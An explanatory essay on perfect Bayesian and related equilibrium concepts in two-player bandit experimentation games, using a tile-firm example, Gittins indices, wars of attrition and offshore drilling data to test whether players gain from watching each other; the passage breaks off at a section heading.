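# Perfect Bayesian equilibrium in experimentation games: when players gain from watching one another

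## Experimenting alone and in company: the bandit problem and the equilibrium concepts

In an experimentation game, several players repeatedly choose between two options, called arms. The safe arm has a known average payoff, while the risky arm has an unknown quality that is the same for every player. To experiment is to choose the risky arm while its quality is still uncertain. Players can observe something of what the others do or earn, so they may learn about the risky arm without choosing it themselves. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium (PBE) is one of the standard tools for predicting how rational players would play such a game. It requires every player's plan to be optimal after every history of play, given beliefs that follow Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies.

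Whether players in these games acquire information from one another is a separate question from whether each ends up better off than a player with nobody to watch, and the answers can differ.

As an example, two tile firms each fire one batch a week. A batch comes out either sound, worth 1, or cracked, worth 0. Both firms know how often their usual method gives a sound batch. A new firing technique has come on the market, and nobody knows whether it is better or worse. Every week each firm picks a method, or "arm". The word comes from the slot machine, or one-armed bandit, and mathematicians call such choices bandit problems.

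### The lone player

Suppose firm A experiments alone. The safe arm's average payoff per round, s, is here the chance that the usual method gives a sound batch. Before trying the new technique, A has a prior belief, which is a probability distribution over the technique's possible success rates. If A considers every rate between 0 and 1 equally likely, the expected rate is 0.5. After each batch, A applies Bayes' rule, which gives more weight to the rates that made the observed result likely. A first batch raises the expected rate to 2/3 if it is sound and lowers it to 1/3 if it is cracked. After a successes and b failures, the expected rate is (a + 1)/(a + b + 2).

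Many papers simplify further by assuming that the risky arm is either good or bad. The belief is then a single number p, the probability that the arm is good. If a good arm succeeds with probability h and a bad one with a lower probability l, a success moves the belief from p to ph/(ph + (1 − p)l).

Players also discount future payoffs. A payoff t rounds from now is worth δ^t times its face value, where the discount factor δ lies between 0 and 1, so a steady payoff of x per round is worth x/(1 − δ) in total.

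Now let s be 0.6 and δ be 0.9, so the new technique has the lower average, 0.5 against 0.6. If A uses the usual method for ever, A collects 0.6/0.1 = 6. A can do better by firing one batch the new way, then keeping the technique for ever if the batch is sound and going back to the usual method for ever if it cracks. The first batch is worth 0.5 on average. The later weeks have a total weight of 9, and in them A earns either 2/3 or 0.6 a week, with equal chances. The plan is therefore worth 0.5 + 9 × (1/3 + 0.3) = 6.2. A gives up 0.1 in the first week and gains 0.3 afterwards, because A keeps the technique only when the batch is sound.

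How reliable would the usual method have to be before A stopped bothering? For this one plan the break-even value is s = 3.5/5.5, about 0.636. Better plans exist, since A can also drop the technique after a run of later failures, and they stay worthwhile at higher values of s. The Gittins index, g, is the value of s at which even the best plan only breaks even, so that a lone player is indifferent between the two arms. Weber, in *Multi-armed Bandits and the Gittins Index Theorem*, gives it as

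g = the highest value, over all stopping rules τ, of E[r₀ + δr₁ + … + δ^(τ−1)r_(τ−1)] / E[1 + δ + … + δ^(τ−1)],

where r_t is the risky arm's reward in round t, E stands for the expected value, and a stopping rule settles when to abandon the arm using only results already seen. The top of the fraction is discounted reward and the bottom is discounted time. For A's simple plan they come to 3.5 and 5.5, which gives the 0.636 again. The best rule does better: Weber's table puts the index for A's belief at 0.7029. Gittins proved in the 1970s that a player with any number of independent arms does best by always choosing the one with the highest index.

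Averages mislead because they leave out the option of going back. Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, show this with a search problem. A player holds an open box worth 10, may pay 1 to open either of two closed boxes, and keeps the contents of one box at the end. One closed box holds 14 with probability 1/2, the other holds 18 with probability 1/5, and otherwise they are empty. Net of the fee, the closed boxes average 6 and 2.6, both less than the 10 in hand. But because the player can still keep the 10 if a closed box is empty, opening only the box that may hold 14 yields 11 on average, and opening only the other yields 10.6. The best plan is to start with the box that may hold 18, despite its lower average, and open the other only if that one is empty. This yields 11.4 on average. The indices give the correct order, at 13 for the box that may hold 18 and 12 for the other.

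The index exceeds the arm's average payoff as long as some uncertainty remains. Brânzei and Peres (2019), in *Multiplayer Bandit Learning, from Competition to Cooperation*, prove that the gap is at least δ/2 times the variance of the prior belief. Gittins and Wang (1992), in *The Learning Component of Dynamic Allocation Indices*, found that when arms have equal expected rewards, the more uncertain arm has the larger learning component, both for success-or-failure rewards and for normally distributed ones. In Weber's table, the index falls from 0.7029 with no evidence to 0.6346 after one success and one failure, and to 0.5809 after three of each, while the average stays at 0.5. The index rises with patience, and as δ approaches 1 it climbs towards the highest success rate the player thinks possible.

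A lone player who returns to the safe arm never leaves it again, because no further news about the risky arm comes in to give the player a reason to switch back. This no longer holds when the player can watch others try the risky arm.

### What a second player can see

Firm B faces the same choice. The technique is equally good or bad in both workshops, but the luck of each batch is independent. If A fires a batch the new way and B sees how it turns out, B learns exactly as much as A does, without giving up the 0.1 in expected payoff that A did.

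So A and B each have a reason to wait for the other. Economists call it free-riding when a player experiments less because other players' experiments supply the information. The encouragement effect works in the opposite direction. A may experiment more than a lone player would, because a good result would lead B to experiment later, and A would then learn from B.

How strong either pull is depends on what the firms can observe of each other. Four arrangements matter.

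- Choices and rewards. B sees which method A used and whether the batch was sound. Outcomes are then public, which is the usual assumption in the economic literature on strategic experimentation.
- Choices only. B sees A take delivery of the new equipment but never sees inside the kiln. Outcomes are hidden. Brânzei and Peres study this case.
- Rewards only. B sees A's sales but not A's method. A good week is then weaker evidence for the technique, because the usual method also gives good weeks.
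- Messages. A can tell B how the batch turned out, and B has to decide whether to believe it.

### Nash equilibrium and threats nobody would carry out

A strategy specifies which arm a player chooses next after every history the player might see, including the player's own results. A set of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if no player could gain by switching to a different strategy in advance while the others keep theirs.

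The definition is weak because it allows a plan to include foolish instructions for situations that never arise if everyone follows the equilibrium. Those situations have probability zero, so the instructions do not lower the player's expected payoff, but they can still deter the other players from deviating.

Brânzei and Peres construct a Nash equilibrium of this kind with hidden outcomes. The construction is easiest to follow if both batches turn out alike whenever both firms use the new technique in the same week, for example because the weather determines the result. (If their results were independent, one firm would soon give up while the other carried on, and the construction would fail.) Both firms follow the lone player's best plan, so they get the same results, make the same choices and learn nothing from each other. Each firm also plans to use the old method forever if the other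 departs from this common path.

A cannot gain by deviating. Until the week it deviates, A has learned nothing from B, because B's results were the same as A's. After that week, B uses only the old method, so A learns nothing from watching it. A therefore earns at most what a lone player could, which it was earning already. The strategies form a Nash equilibrium in which neither firm benefits from having a neighbour.

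But suppose s is still 0.6, A departs by staying with the old method in the first week, and B's new-style batch comes out sound. B can now expect at least 2/3 a week by keeping the new technique. To carry out the threat, B would have to settle for 0.6 a week forever just to punish A, which no sensible firm would do.

### Perfect Bayesian equilibrium and beliefs after a surprise

When players know all the payoffs and see all the moves, theorists can use an older remedy, subgame perfection, which requires the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium in every part of the game that could stand as a game by itself. Manea (2010), in *14.126 Game Theory*, explains why this does not help when nature has made a hidden move at the start. The whole game is then the only part that can stand by itself, because B's best choice halfway through depends on what B believes at that point.

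PBE therefore specifies a belief for every player at every history, along with the players' strategies. At every history, the rest of a player's plan must be optimal given the player's belief there, and beliefs must follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies. *Perfect Bayesian equilibrium and sequential equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1991) gives the standard formal treatment. *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium* (Battigalli, 2026) shows that, if beliefs are consistent in this sense, we can establish optimality by checking only that no player gains by departing from the plan at a single point and then returning to it.

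PBE rules out B's threat only if B's belief after A's surprise is reasonable, and Bayes' rule does not guarantee that. Updating on a move means dividing by its probability. A's departure had probability zero, so the rule gives no answer and the belief has to be specified separately. If B were free to believe anything, B could take A's refusal as proof that the technique is worthless, whether or not there had been a sound batch. Going back to the old method for ever would then be optimal, and the threat would be credible again. The problem is general. Merotto and Wolitzky (2026), in *Conditional Probability Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium*, remark that the weakest version of PBE, which leaves such beliefs unrestricted, adds few restrictions to those of Nash equilibrium.

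B's inference is wrong because A had seen no results when choosing in the first week. A knew no more about the technique than B did, so B could not have learned anything about it from A's choice. Game theorists call the corresponding condition "no signaling what you don't know". Under this condition, B's belief responds only to B's own sound batch, the expected success rate is 2/3, and the threat is no longer credible. Brânzei and Peres define PBE with Bayes' rule applying on paths of positive probability, so their verdict that the threat is not credible also depends on this further condition.

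Watson (2025), in *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium*, explains how Fudenberg and Tirole made the concept precise for games with observed moves and independent private information. The belief about a player may depend on the earlier public history and on that player's own latest move, but not on the latest moves of others. Players update their beliefs by Bayes' rule wherever possible, and their beliefs about different players stay independent. Experimentation games with hidden outcomes do not quite belong to this class, because A's and B's results come from the same technique, so the firms' private information is correlated.

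Watson also gives an example of what can go wrong without the condition. A sender who does not know whether the state is 0 or 1 chooses a test of it, and a receiver sees both the test and its result before acting. Without the condition, there is an equilibrium in which an unexpected choice of test convinces the receiver that the state is 0, even though the result points to 1. The receiver treats the choice as revealing a fact the sender never knew, and the sender picks a test to avoid that reaction.

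All definitions of PBE require players to choose optimally given their beliefs and to use Bayes' rule along the expected path of play, but they differ on what players should believe after a surprise. Battigalli judges that no notion of PBE is universally accepted, despite its use in applied work.

### Sequential equilibrium

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Sequential Equilibria*, had already proposed a way to fill the gap without a list of conditions. They suppose that every player sometimes slips, so that each possible choice has a positive probability at every point. Every history can then occur, and Bayes' rule gives a belief everywhere. A sequential equilibrium is a set of strategies and beliefs in which every choice is optimal given the beliefs, and the beliefs are the limits of those that Bayes' rule gives as the probability of slips goes to zero and play approaches the equilibrium strategies.

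In the tile example, this produces the sensible answer by itself. A cannot tell a good technique from a bad one in the first week, so A is as likely to slip in either case, and B learns nothing from the slip. All the usual extra conditions on PBE follow from the construction in the same way. Manea prefers sequential equilibrium because the literature has no single clear definition of PBE, and different authors impose different conditions under that name. Applied researchers mostly do not share this preference. Watson explains that the sequences of slips are cumbersome to build, that researchers sometimes want to allow a wider range of beliefs, and that sequential equilibrium is not defined for games with infinitely many possible actions.

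There is also a case against assuming that mistakes are independent. Merotto and Wolitzky describe three firms that can each invest or stay out. An investor earns the number of investing firms minus 3/2, and a firm that stays out earns nothing. Two upstream firms move at the same time, and the third sees only one of their choices before it moves. In equilibrium, all three invest. If the third firm instead sees an upstream firm stay out, sequential equilibrium requires it to treat this as an isolated mistake, keep believing that the unseen firm invested, and invest too, for a profit of 1/2. But it might reasonably suspect a shock that hit both upstream firms, in which case investing would lose 1/2. Merotto and Wolitzky's own version of PBE allows this suspicion. This matters for experimentation games whenever players might share a source of news that the model leaves out. When the model is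 complete and a player has seen nothing, as with A in the first week, the stricter condition seems right to me, because the player's choice can't reveal information the player doesn't have.

### One shared belief, or beliefs about beliefs

Much of this difficulty disappears when outcomes are public. The firms start from the same prior and see the same results, so after every history they hold the same belief about the technique, and B does not need to guess A's reasons.

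That shared belief allows a simpler equilibrium concept, Markov perfect equilibrium (MPE), in which each player's choice depends only on the current shared belief and the strategies are optimal from every belief onwards. Two histories that lead to the same belief must therefore lead to the same play, so a firm cannot punish its neighbour for last week's free-riding. Hörner, Klein and Rady (2021), in *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games*, report that practically all papers on strategic experimentation with public outcomes use MPE. They relax it to strongly symmetric equilibrium, in which all players continue in the same way, whatever each did before. They work in discrete rounds because PBE is hard even to define in continuous time.

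When outcomes are hidden, players have no shared belief on which to base their play, so researchers use Nash equilibrium or PBE. B must infer A's results from A's choices, and what a choice reveals depends on A's strategy. Suppose A plays as a lone player would, with the uniform prior and δ at 0.9. One failure lowers the index from 0.7029 to 0.5001, and one success raises it to 0.8001. If s is 0.6, A keeps the technique after a success and drops it after a failure, so A's second choice fully reveals the first result. If s is 0.45, A keeps the technique in either case, so B learns nothing about A's results until the third choice, when A drops the technique only if both batches cracked.

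A is also watching B, so A may stay on because of its own success or because of something B did. To interpret A's choices, B must consider what A has concluded from B's earlier choices, and A faces the same problem in interpreting B's. Players thus hold beliefs about each other's beliefs, and after an unexpected move it can be hard to tell which beliefs are reasonable.

### The solo payoff as a floor

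The solo payoff is the highest expected total payoff a player can get with nobody to watch. A player makes a strict gain if their equilibrium payoff is higher than their solo payoff.

In any Nash equilibrium, each player gets at least the solo payoff, provided players care only about their own rewards and one player's choice does not change the rewards another gets from an arm. A player can always follow the lone player's best plan and ignore everything the others do, earn or say, which yields exactly the solo payoff. In a Nash equilibrium no alternative plan beats the player's own, so the equilibrium payoff is at least as high. These conditions matter. For example, a player who wants to earn more than a rival may do poorly with a plan that ignores the rival, since the rival can copy it.

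The same reasoning limits free-riding. If s is below g, a player who never played the risky arm would earn s per round, which is less than the solo payoff. Brânzei and Peres conclude that in every Nash equilibrium each player experiments with positive probability. If s is at or above g, this no longer holds, and there is a PBE in which all players play only the safe arm.

Under the same proviso, a player can strictly gain only by learning from others, because a player who learns nothing from them is in effect alone and cannot beat the best solo plan. But information that would not change any of B's choices is worth nothing to B, however accurate it is. Even when every player sees every result, a gain is not guaranteed. Hörner and colleagues show that the lowest average payoff in any equilibrium of their game approaches the solo payoff as the time between choices shrinks.

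## A two-player game in which one try settles the question

Suppose the tile firms' new technique either gives a sound batch every week, with probability 0.3, or cracks every batch, with probability 0.7. A firm that tries it once learns which is true. The usual method now gives a sound batch 70% of the time, so s is 0.7, and δ is still 0.9. Both firms choose simultaneously each week, and outcomes are hidden. This game is small enough to solve by hand. In its equilibria the firms learn from each other, but they are not both better off for it.

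### What a try is worth, and what a wait is worth

A firm that never tries the technique earns 0.7/0.1 = 7. Trying it lowers that week's expected earnings by 0.4, because the technique yields 0.3 on average and the usual method 0.7. But the try also gives the firm a 0.3 chance of earning 1 instead of 0.7 in every later week. Those weeks have a total discounted weight of 9, so this chance is worth 0.3 × 0.3 × 9 = 0.81. The solo payoff is therefore 7 − 0.4 + 0.81 = 7.41. Waiting a week would lower it to 0.7 + 0.9 × 7.41 = 7.369, so a lone firm tries at once.

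The same calculation gives the Gittins index, g = 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9 × g, so g = 0.3/0.37, or about 0.811. The usual method, at 0.7, is well below that.

If A tries the technique in week 1 while B stays with the usual method, A knows the answer by week 2 and either keeps the technique or drops it. B uses the usual method again in week 2, sees what A does, and copies A from week 3 on. B never loses the 0.4, but B's extra earnings start a week later than A's and are worth 0.3 × 0.3 × 8.1 = 0.729. B's total is 7.729.

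B could also try the technique in week 2 instead of waiting for A's choice. Valued from that week, trying is worth 7.41, while waiting one more week is worth 0.7 + 0.9 × (0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 7) = 7.81, so B waits. As long as the other firm tries, holding back is worth 0.319 more than trying.

### Why both firms trying at once is not a PBE

If both firms follow the lone player's plan, both try in week 1 and get 7.41 each. B would rather hold back and get 7.729. A can stop B only by hiding the result, which it would do by carrying out the threat described earlier, to use the old method forever if B departs from the plan. B's best alternative would then be to try a week late and get 7.369, which is less than 7.41. Trying together is therefore a Nash equilibrium when both firms make this threat.

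A threat to keep using the technique forever, even if batches crack, would work equally well because it also hides the result. The threat would still work if A's choices revealed nothing for only six weeks after B held back, because B could then expect at most 7.387 from holding back, which is too little. With five weeks of secrecy, B could expect 7.430, and the threat would fail.

PBE rules out all such threats, because after a sound batch A would lose 0.3 a week by not using the technique. Renault, Solan and Vieille (2025), in *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs*, likewise note that in a related game where only a good risky arm ever pays, the only sequentially rational plan after a success is to choose the risky arm every time. After a cracked batch, A is equally certain to go back to the old method.

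The result here doesn't depend on what a firm may believe after a surprise, unlike the verdict on the threat in the earlier tile example. A bad technique never produces a sound batch, so a firm that gets one must believe the technique is good, even under the weakest version of PBE. Whatever happened before, a firm that has tried the technique reveals the result by its next choice. B therefore gains by holding back whenever A is certain to try, so the firms cannot both be certain to try in the same week.

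### One firm goes first

In one kind of PBE, a designated firm, say A, tries the technique as long as nobody has tried it, while B uses the old method. A firm that has tried the technique keeps it if the batch was sound and drops it if not. A firm that has only watched uses the old method for one more week and then copies. A gets exactly 7.41 and B gets 7.729.

To confirm that this is a PBE, it is enough to check single departures from the plan, by the result of Battigalli's described earlier.

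- Nobody has tried yet. A gets 7.41 by trying now and 7.369 by trying next week, and B will not step in. B gets 7.729 by waiting and 7.41 by trying.
- A was supposed to try and did not. A had no information when it held back, so B still gives the technique a 0.3 chance. B expects A to try this week instead, and the payoffs are the same as before.
- Exactly one firm has tried. That firm knows the answer and acts on it. The other gets 7.81 by waiting for the next choice and 7.41 by trying.
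- A firm that has tried later contradicts its own first choice, for example by dropping the technique and then taking it up again. The watcher can keep its first conclusion until it has a batch of its own to go by. What the watcher believes makes no difference to the other firm's earnings, so it gives that firm no reason to send a false signal.

This equilibrium requires B to keep holding back in the second case. If A expected B to take over the job after A held back, A would hold back, because waiting a week and then watching B is worth 0.7 + 0.9 × 7.729 = 7.656. A mirror-image equilibrium has B going first, and each firm prefers the equilibrium in which the other goes first. The rules of the game don't determine which one is played.

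### Neither firm goes first

If the firms have no way of settling who tries, the natural prediction is symmetric. Each firm tries with the same probability q every week until somebody has tried. A firm will only randomise if trying and waiting are worth the same to it. Trying is worth 7.41. Waiting is worth 7.729 if the other firm tries this week and 7.369 if it doesn't. So

7.729q + 7.369(1 − q) = 7.41,

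which gives q = 0.041/0.36, or about 0.114. A firm that waits has a 0.114 chance of gaining 0.319 and a 0.886 chance of losing 0.041, and these balance exactly.

This is also a PBE. Neither firm has private information, so the firms learn nothing from a week in which neither tries. They therefore face the same choice with the same belief every week until one of them tries. After that, the checks already made apply.

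Each firm gets exactly 7.41, the same as it would get if neither could see the other, because delay and duplicated tries offset the benefit of watching. In about 94% of cases only one firm makes the first try, and the other learns the answer by watching. But the chance that somebody tries in a given week is about 0.215, so the first try comes on average in week 4.7, whereas a lone firm would try in week 1. In the other 6% of cases both firms make the first try in the same week, which wastes one of the tries.

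### Letting the firms see each other's batches

If outcomes were public, B would learn the result in the week of A's try and could act on it a week earlier. Waiting while the other firm tries would then be worth 7 + 0.81 = 7.81. B would save the 0.4 that A spends and lose no time.

The designated-firm equilibrium still exists, with payoffs of 7.41 for A and 7.81 for B. In the symmetric equilibrium, waiting is now more attractive, so each firm must try less often to keep the other indifferent, with q = 0.041/0.441, or about 0.093.

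| | Hidden outcomes | Public outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Try at once | 7.41 | 7.41 |
| Wait while the other firm tries | 7.729 | 7.81 |
| Wait in vain for a week, then try | 7.369 | 7.369 |
| Weekly chance of trying, symmetric equilibrium | 0.114 | 0.093 |
| Average week of the first try | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| Each firm's payoff, symmetric equilibrium | 7.41 | 7.41 |

The watching firm learns the result of a try one week sooner, but the try happens almost exactly one week later, so neither firm gains anything from the faster news.

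When outcomes are public, trying together is no longer even a Nash equilibrium. A cannot hide its result, so no threat can deter B from holding back.

### Delay as a war of attrition

Game theorists call this kind of contest a war of attrition. Each side loses something in every round in which neither gives way, and the one that holds out longer gets a prize. The model first described conflicts between animals. Here, giving way means trying the technique, and the prize is the other firm's result. In the symmetric equilibrium, each side is willing to give way at once, so its expected payoff is no higher than if it did, and the losses from delay cancel out the whole value of the prize.

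Hendricks and Porter (1996), in *The Timing and Incidence of Exploratory Drilling on Offshore Wildcat Tracts*, apply this model to oil. Two firms hold neighbouring leases, drilling results are public, and a dry well next door is bad news about one's own tract. Let V be the expected profit from drilling now and W the expected profit from deciding after the neighbour's result. When V is positive but less than δW, each firm prefers the other to go first. Their symmetric equilibrium has each firm drilling with probability

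q = (1 − δ)V / (δ(W − V))

per period, and each firm's expected payoff is exactly V. The tile game with public outcomes obeys the same formula. Measured from the 7 that a firm can always have, V is 0.41 and W is 0.9, which gives the 0.093 again.

Real leases expired after five years, so in the model any firm still waiting drills in the last quarter if its lease is worth drilling. Hendricks and Porter put q at roughly 0.05, using a quarterly δ of 0.99, an average profit of $3.65 million and a 50% chance of losing $1.5 million on a dry hole. The chance that both firms wait until the last of the 20 quarters is then about 15%.

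Hendricks and Porter's records cover 2,255 leases off Texas and Louisiana, sold between 1954 and 1979. The share of undrilled tracts on which drilling began fell for about three years, then rose to a peak in quarter 20. About 24% of tracts were never drilled. A rush before a deadline could have other causes, but oil and gas prices barely moved for most of the period, so an isolated owner would have had little reason to wait. Where more than ten neighbouring tracts were sold together, drilling mostly continued into the final year. In smaller groups it often stopped earlier, and Hendricks and Porter think those firms may have coordinated.

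The oil model also has equilibria in which one firm drills first without delay. Hendricks and Porter set them aside, partly because models in which firms also hold private information usually have a single equilibrium, which resembles the one where firms randomise. In practice, unequal holdings can determine which firm drills first. A firm with many leases in an area wants early results to guide its later decisions, so it cannot credibly refuse to go first.

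Private information can make the delay worse. *Asymmetric information, information externalities, and efficiency* (Hendricks and Kovenock, 1989) studies a two-period drilling game in which each firm has its own seismic survey. A firm that waits suggests to the other that its survey was poor. Both firms can therefore become more pessimistic and let their leases lapse, even when the two surveys together would justify a well. The tile firms don't have this problem because neither has private information before the first try.

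Chamley and Gale (1994), in *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment*, reach the same conclusion about payoffs with any number of investors. Each investor has either one promising project or none, and having one is a sign that conditions are good for everybody. Investing reveals the project to the others, so investors wait. According to Ohio State University lecture notes on the paper, there is only one symmetric PBE outcome, and its expected profits are the same as if investors couldn't observe one another.

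Adding more firms does not help in the tile game either, as each firm's expected payoff stays at 7.41. A firm is indifferent between trying and waiting when the chance that at least one other firm tries in a given week is 0.114, however many others there are. Each firm therefore tries less often as the number of firms grows, and the first try comes later. On average it comes in week 4.7 with two firms and week 6.0 with three, and the average approaches 8.8 in a very large industry.

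### No equilibrium in which both firms gain

This game has other PBE besides the two kinds described here. For example, A may be designated for week 1, with both firms randomising from week 2 if A does not try. But no equilibrium gives both firms more than 7.41.

To see why, suppose that nobody has tried yet and both firms expect more than 7.41 from this week on. A try is worth exactly 7.41 whatever the other firm does, because the firm that tries learns everything from its own batch. So neither firm tries this week. Each earns only 0.7 this week, less than a week's share of what it expects, so it must expect even more from next week on. By the same reasoning, neither tries next week, or ever. But firms that never try get only 7, which contradicts the assumption that they expect more than 7.41.

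The argument covers every Nash equilibrium, whether outcomes are hidden or public. Requiring credible plans removes the equilibrium in which the firms move in step and learn nothing from each other. In the remaining equilibria, at least one firm may get its answer by watching the other. But it does not guarantee that both firms strictly gain, and Brânzei and Peres's theorem that every player does has to be tested against this game.

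The obstacle is that whoever tries first has nothing left to learn. If one batch settled only part of the question, A could try first and still benefit later from watching B.

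## Rivals, partners and neutral players who see choices but not rewards

In the one-try game, the firm that went first had nothing left to learn, and the firms never both gained. Brânzei and Peres study a much wider class of risky arms with hidden outcomes. They have a theorem that every player strictly gains in every PBE if s is in a certain range. The one-try game is in that range, so either the theorem or the analysis of the game is wrong.

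In the model, every reward is a success or a failure, and the two players share a prior belief about the risky arm's success rate, with mean m and variance w. Each try is a separate draw. A player's utility is their own total reward plus λ times the other player's.

When λ is −1 the players are rivals, and each cares only about the difference between the two totals, so one player's gain is the other's loss. When λ is 0 they are neutral, like the tile firms, and each cares only about its own earnings. When λ is 1 they are partners who want the largest joint total. Partners may agree on a plan before play starts, but after that they can communicate only through their choices of arm.

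### Rivals wait for each other

Suppose the tile firms are rivals and B plans to use the old method until A first tries the new technique, and for one more week after that. From then on, B will copy whatever A did the week before.

Let X be A's expected discounted earnings from the week after its first try onwards. Counting from the week of the try, A earns m + δX. B earns s in that week and s again in the next, and then repeats A's record one week late, which makes s + δs + δ²X. A's lead is therefore

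m − s(1 + δ) + δ(1 − δ)X.

B's choices only repeat A's own, so A learns nothing from them and can earn no more than a lone player. If s is at most g, a lone player earns at most g/(1 − δ), which means that m + δX is at most g/(1 − δ). Putting this into the formula shows that A's lead is at most

g + mδ − s(1 + δ).

This is negative whenever s is above (mδ + g)/(1 + δ), a value between m and g. A firm that tries first against this plan then falls behind on average.

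So rivals never try the technique in any Nash equilibrium when s is above that value. The game is symmetric and one side's gain is the other's loss, so its value is zero and an equilibrium plan at least draws against every opposing plan. A plan with any chance of trying first would lose to B's wait-and-copy plan, so it can't be an equilibrium plan. Brânzei and Peres use p\* for the exact value of s above which rivals never try the technique, so their result is that p\* is at most (mδ + g)/(1 + δ).

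With the uniform prior and δ = 0.9, the bound is 0.607. A lone firm would try the technique at any s up to 0.703. When s is between these values, a firm would experiment alone but not against a rival, because most of what it discovers goes to the rival a week later.

Although both rivals stay with the old method forever, "always use the old method" is not an equilibrium plan when s is below g. If B were committed to it, A could gain by following the lone player's plan. B's plan must therefore include copying A, even though B never has occasion to do so in equilibrium.

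The same reasoning is even simpler when the game has a known last week and no discounting. B's record is then A's record delayed by a week, so nearly everything cancels when we subtract B's total from A's. A's expected lead is m plus A's expected earnings in the final week, minus 2s. If M is the highest success rate the prior allows, rivals never try when s is above (m + M)/2. But a lone player tries at any s below M if the game is long enough.

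### Why rivals are still not short-sighted

A short-sighted player chooses the arm with the higher average payoff this week, so they never try the technique when s is above m. When outcomes are public, this is also the best policy for a rival. Trying the technique would lower A's expected payoff this week, and B would learn exactly as much from the result as A does, so A has nothing to gain.

When outcomes are hidden, A knows its result for a week before B can react to it. If the first batch is sound, A uses the technique again in week 2, while B still doesn't know the result. Brânzei and Peres show that this head start justifies trying the technique when s is only slightly above m.

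In their proof, A tries in week 1 and B does not. In week 2, A tosses a coin to decide whether to continue regardless of the first result or only if the batch was sound. If B uses the old method in week 2, acting on the result gives A an expected lead that week, and A goes into week 3 knowing at least as much as B. If B tries in week 2, the later advantage is harder to work out, because A has two results to B's one if it continued but may know less than B if it stopped. Averaged over the coin toss, A's unknown gain in the first case at least offsets any loss in the second.

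The variance w enters because it equals the chance of a success times the amount by which a success raises the expected rate. For the uniform prior, this is 1/2 × (2/3 − 1/2) = 1/12.

The paper states that both rivals try in the first week whenever s is below m + δw/2. However, the printed proof gives one term the wrong sign and leaves out of the average what A gives up by trying a second time. Correcting these errors reduces the margin above m from δw/2 to δw/(2 + δ(1 + m)). The margin is still positive, so the conclusion that rivals sometimes give up some immediate payoff to experiment still holds. For the uniform prior with δ = 0.9, the corrected argument covers values of s up to 0.522.

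For very patient rivals with a uniform prior, a separate argument gives tighter bounds. As δ approaches 1, both rivals try if s is below 5/9 (about 0.556), and neither ever tries if s is above 2 − √2 (about 0.586).

The lower figure comes from the first two weeks. Suppose A tries, repeats the technique only after a sound batch, and B uses the old method in both weeks. A earns 1/2 in the first week and 1/3 + s/2 in the second, on average, while B earns 2s. A's lead is 5/6 − 3s/2, which is positive below 5/9, and afterwards A can at least draw because it knows at least as much as B. (If B tries in the second week instead, A stays ahead for s up to 0.65.)

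The upper figure comes from the wait-and-copy plan. A firm that knew the true rate would earn 1/2 + s²/2 on average, and A's long-run average can't exceed that. So A's lead is at most 1/2 + (1/2 + s²/2) − 2s, which is negative when s is above 2 − √2.

A lone player's index approaches 1 under the same conditions. Patience makes a lone firm willing to give up almost any alternative in order to experiment, but it does little to make a rival more willing, because a rival's head start lasts only about a week however long the game goes on.

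Brânzei and Peres leave open whether a single cutoff separates the values of s at which rivals certainly try from those at which they never do, and whether rivals ever need to randomise.

### Partners experiment beyond the index

Partners try the technique at some values of s above g, where a lone player would not. At s = g, a lone player is indifferent, so A can follow the best experimenting plan without lowering its expected payoff. B waits and copies, as before. By the formula for A's lead, B ends up ahead of A by at least δ(g − m). Together they therefore earn strictly more than if both stayed with the old method.

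If s is slightly above g, A loses on balance by experimenting, but B gains more than A loses. The argument holds until s exceeds g by δ(1 − δ)(g − m)/2. With a uniform prior and δ = 0.9, that margin is only 0.009, so partners experiment for values of s up to at least 0.712.

Partners also stop experimenting above ((1 − δ)m + 2δM)/(1 + δ), which is below M. Brânzei and Peres derive this limit from the best possible case, in which one partner tries once and both then enjoy the highest conceivable rate for ever.

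The one-try technique allows exact figures. If A tries it first as a rival while B waits, A loses s − 0.3 in week 1 and gains 0.27(1 − s) in week 2, after which B has caught up. The loss equals the gain at s = 0.449. If they are partners, the loss is the same, but the gain includes A's improvement from week 2 on and B's from week 3 on, so the two are equal at s = 0.886. The table gives the highest s at which the players try the technique, with δ at 0.9.

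| | One-try technique (m = 0.3) | Uniform prior (m = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals | 0.449 | between 0.522 and 0.607 |
| Lone player | 0.811 | 0.703 |
| Partners | 0.886 | between 0.712 and 0.974 |

### Neutral players: somebody always tries

Brânzei and Peres prove a two-part theorem for neutral players. The first part is that if s is below g, then in every Nash equilibrium at least one player tries the risky arm with probability 1, and the chance that nobody has tried it by round t falls exponentially in t.

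The proof uses the solo payoff as a floor. Let α be the solo payoff expressed as an average per week, so that α is 0.741 in the one-try game. Let Φ be the chance that somebody tries within the first k weeks. Even on the most generous assumptions, a firm earns only s a week while nobody has tried, and never more than 1 a week. Its weekly average is therefore at most

(1 − δ^k)(s + Φ(1 − s)) + δ^k.

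In equilibrium this must be at least α. If k is large enough that δ^k is less than (α − s)/2, then Φ must be at least (α − s)/2. If k weeks pass without a try, nobody has learned anything, so the same bound applies to the next k weeks, and so on.

The bound is very loose. In the one-try game it guarantees a chance of about 2% in every 37 weeks, whereas the chance in the symmetric equilibrium is 21.5% every week. But it still rules out any chance that both firms wait for ever.

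### The argument that both players gain

The second part of the theorem concerns values of s between p\* and g, where rivals would never try but a lone player would. Brânzei and Peres argue by contradiction that every PBE in this range gives each neutral player strictly more than the solo payoff.

1. Suppose that some PBE gives B exactly the solo payoff.
2. Let B switch to a different plan. B now uses the safe arm until A first tries the risky one. From then on, B plays as a rival would, choosing whatever is best for beating A's total.
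3. A keeps to its equilibrium plan. Because the equilibrium is perfect Bayesian, A still earns at least the solo payoff.
4. A player who never tries earns less than the solo payoff, and B will not go first. So A must try with positive probability.
5. If A never tries, the two earn the same. If A does try, B earns more than A on average, because s is above p\* and a rival who goes first loses.
6. B therefore earns strictly more than A overall, and A earns at least the solo payoff. B has gained by switching, so the original strategies were not an equilibrium.

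The claim is appealing because a firm that gains nothing from its neighbour could let the neighbour go first and then beat it. Brânzei and Peres repeat the claim unchanged in the abstract of the 2021 conference version of their paper.

### Where the argument fails

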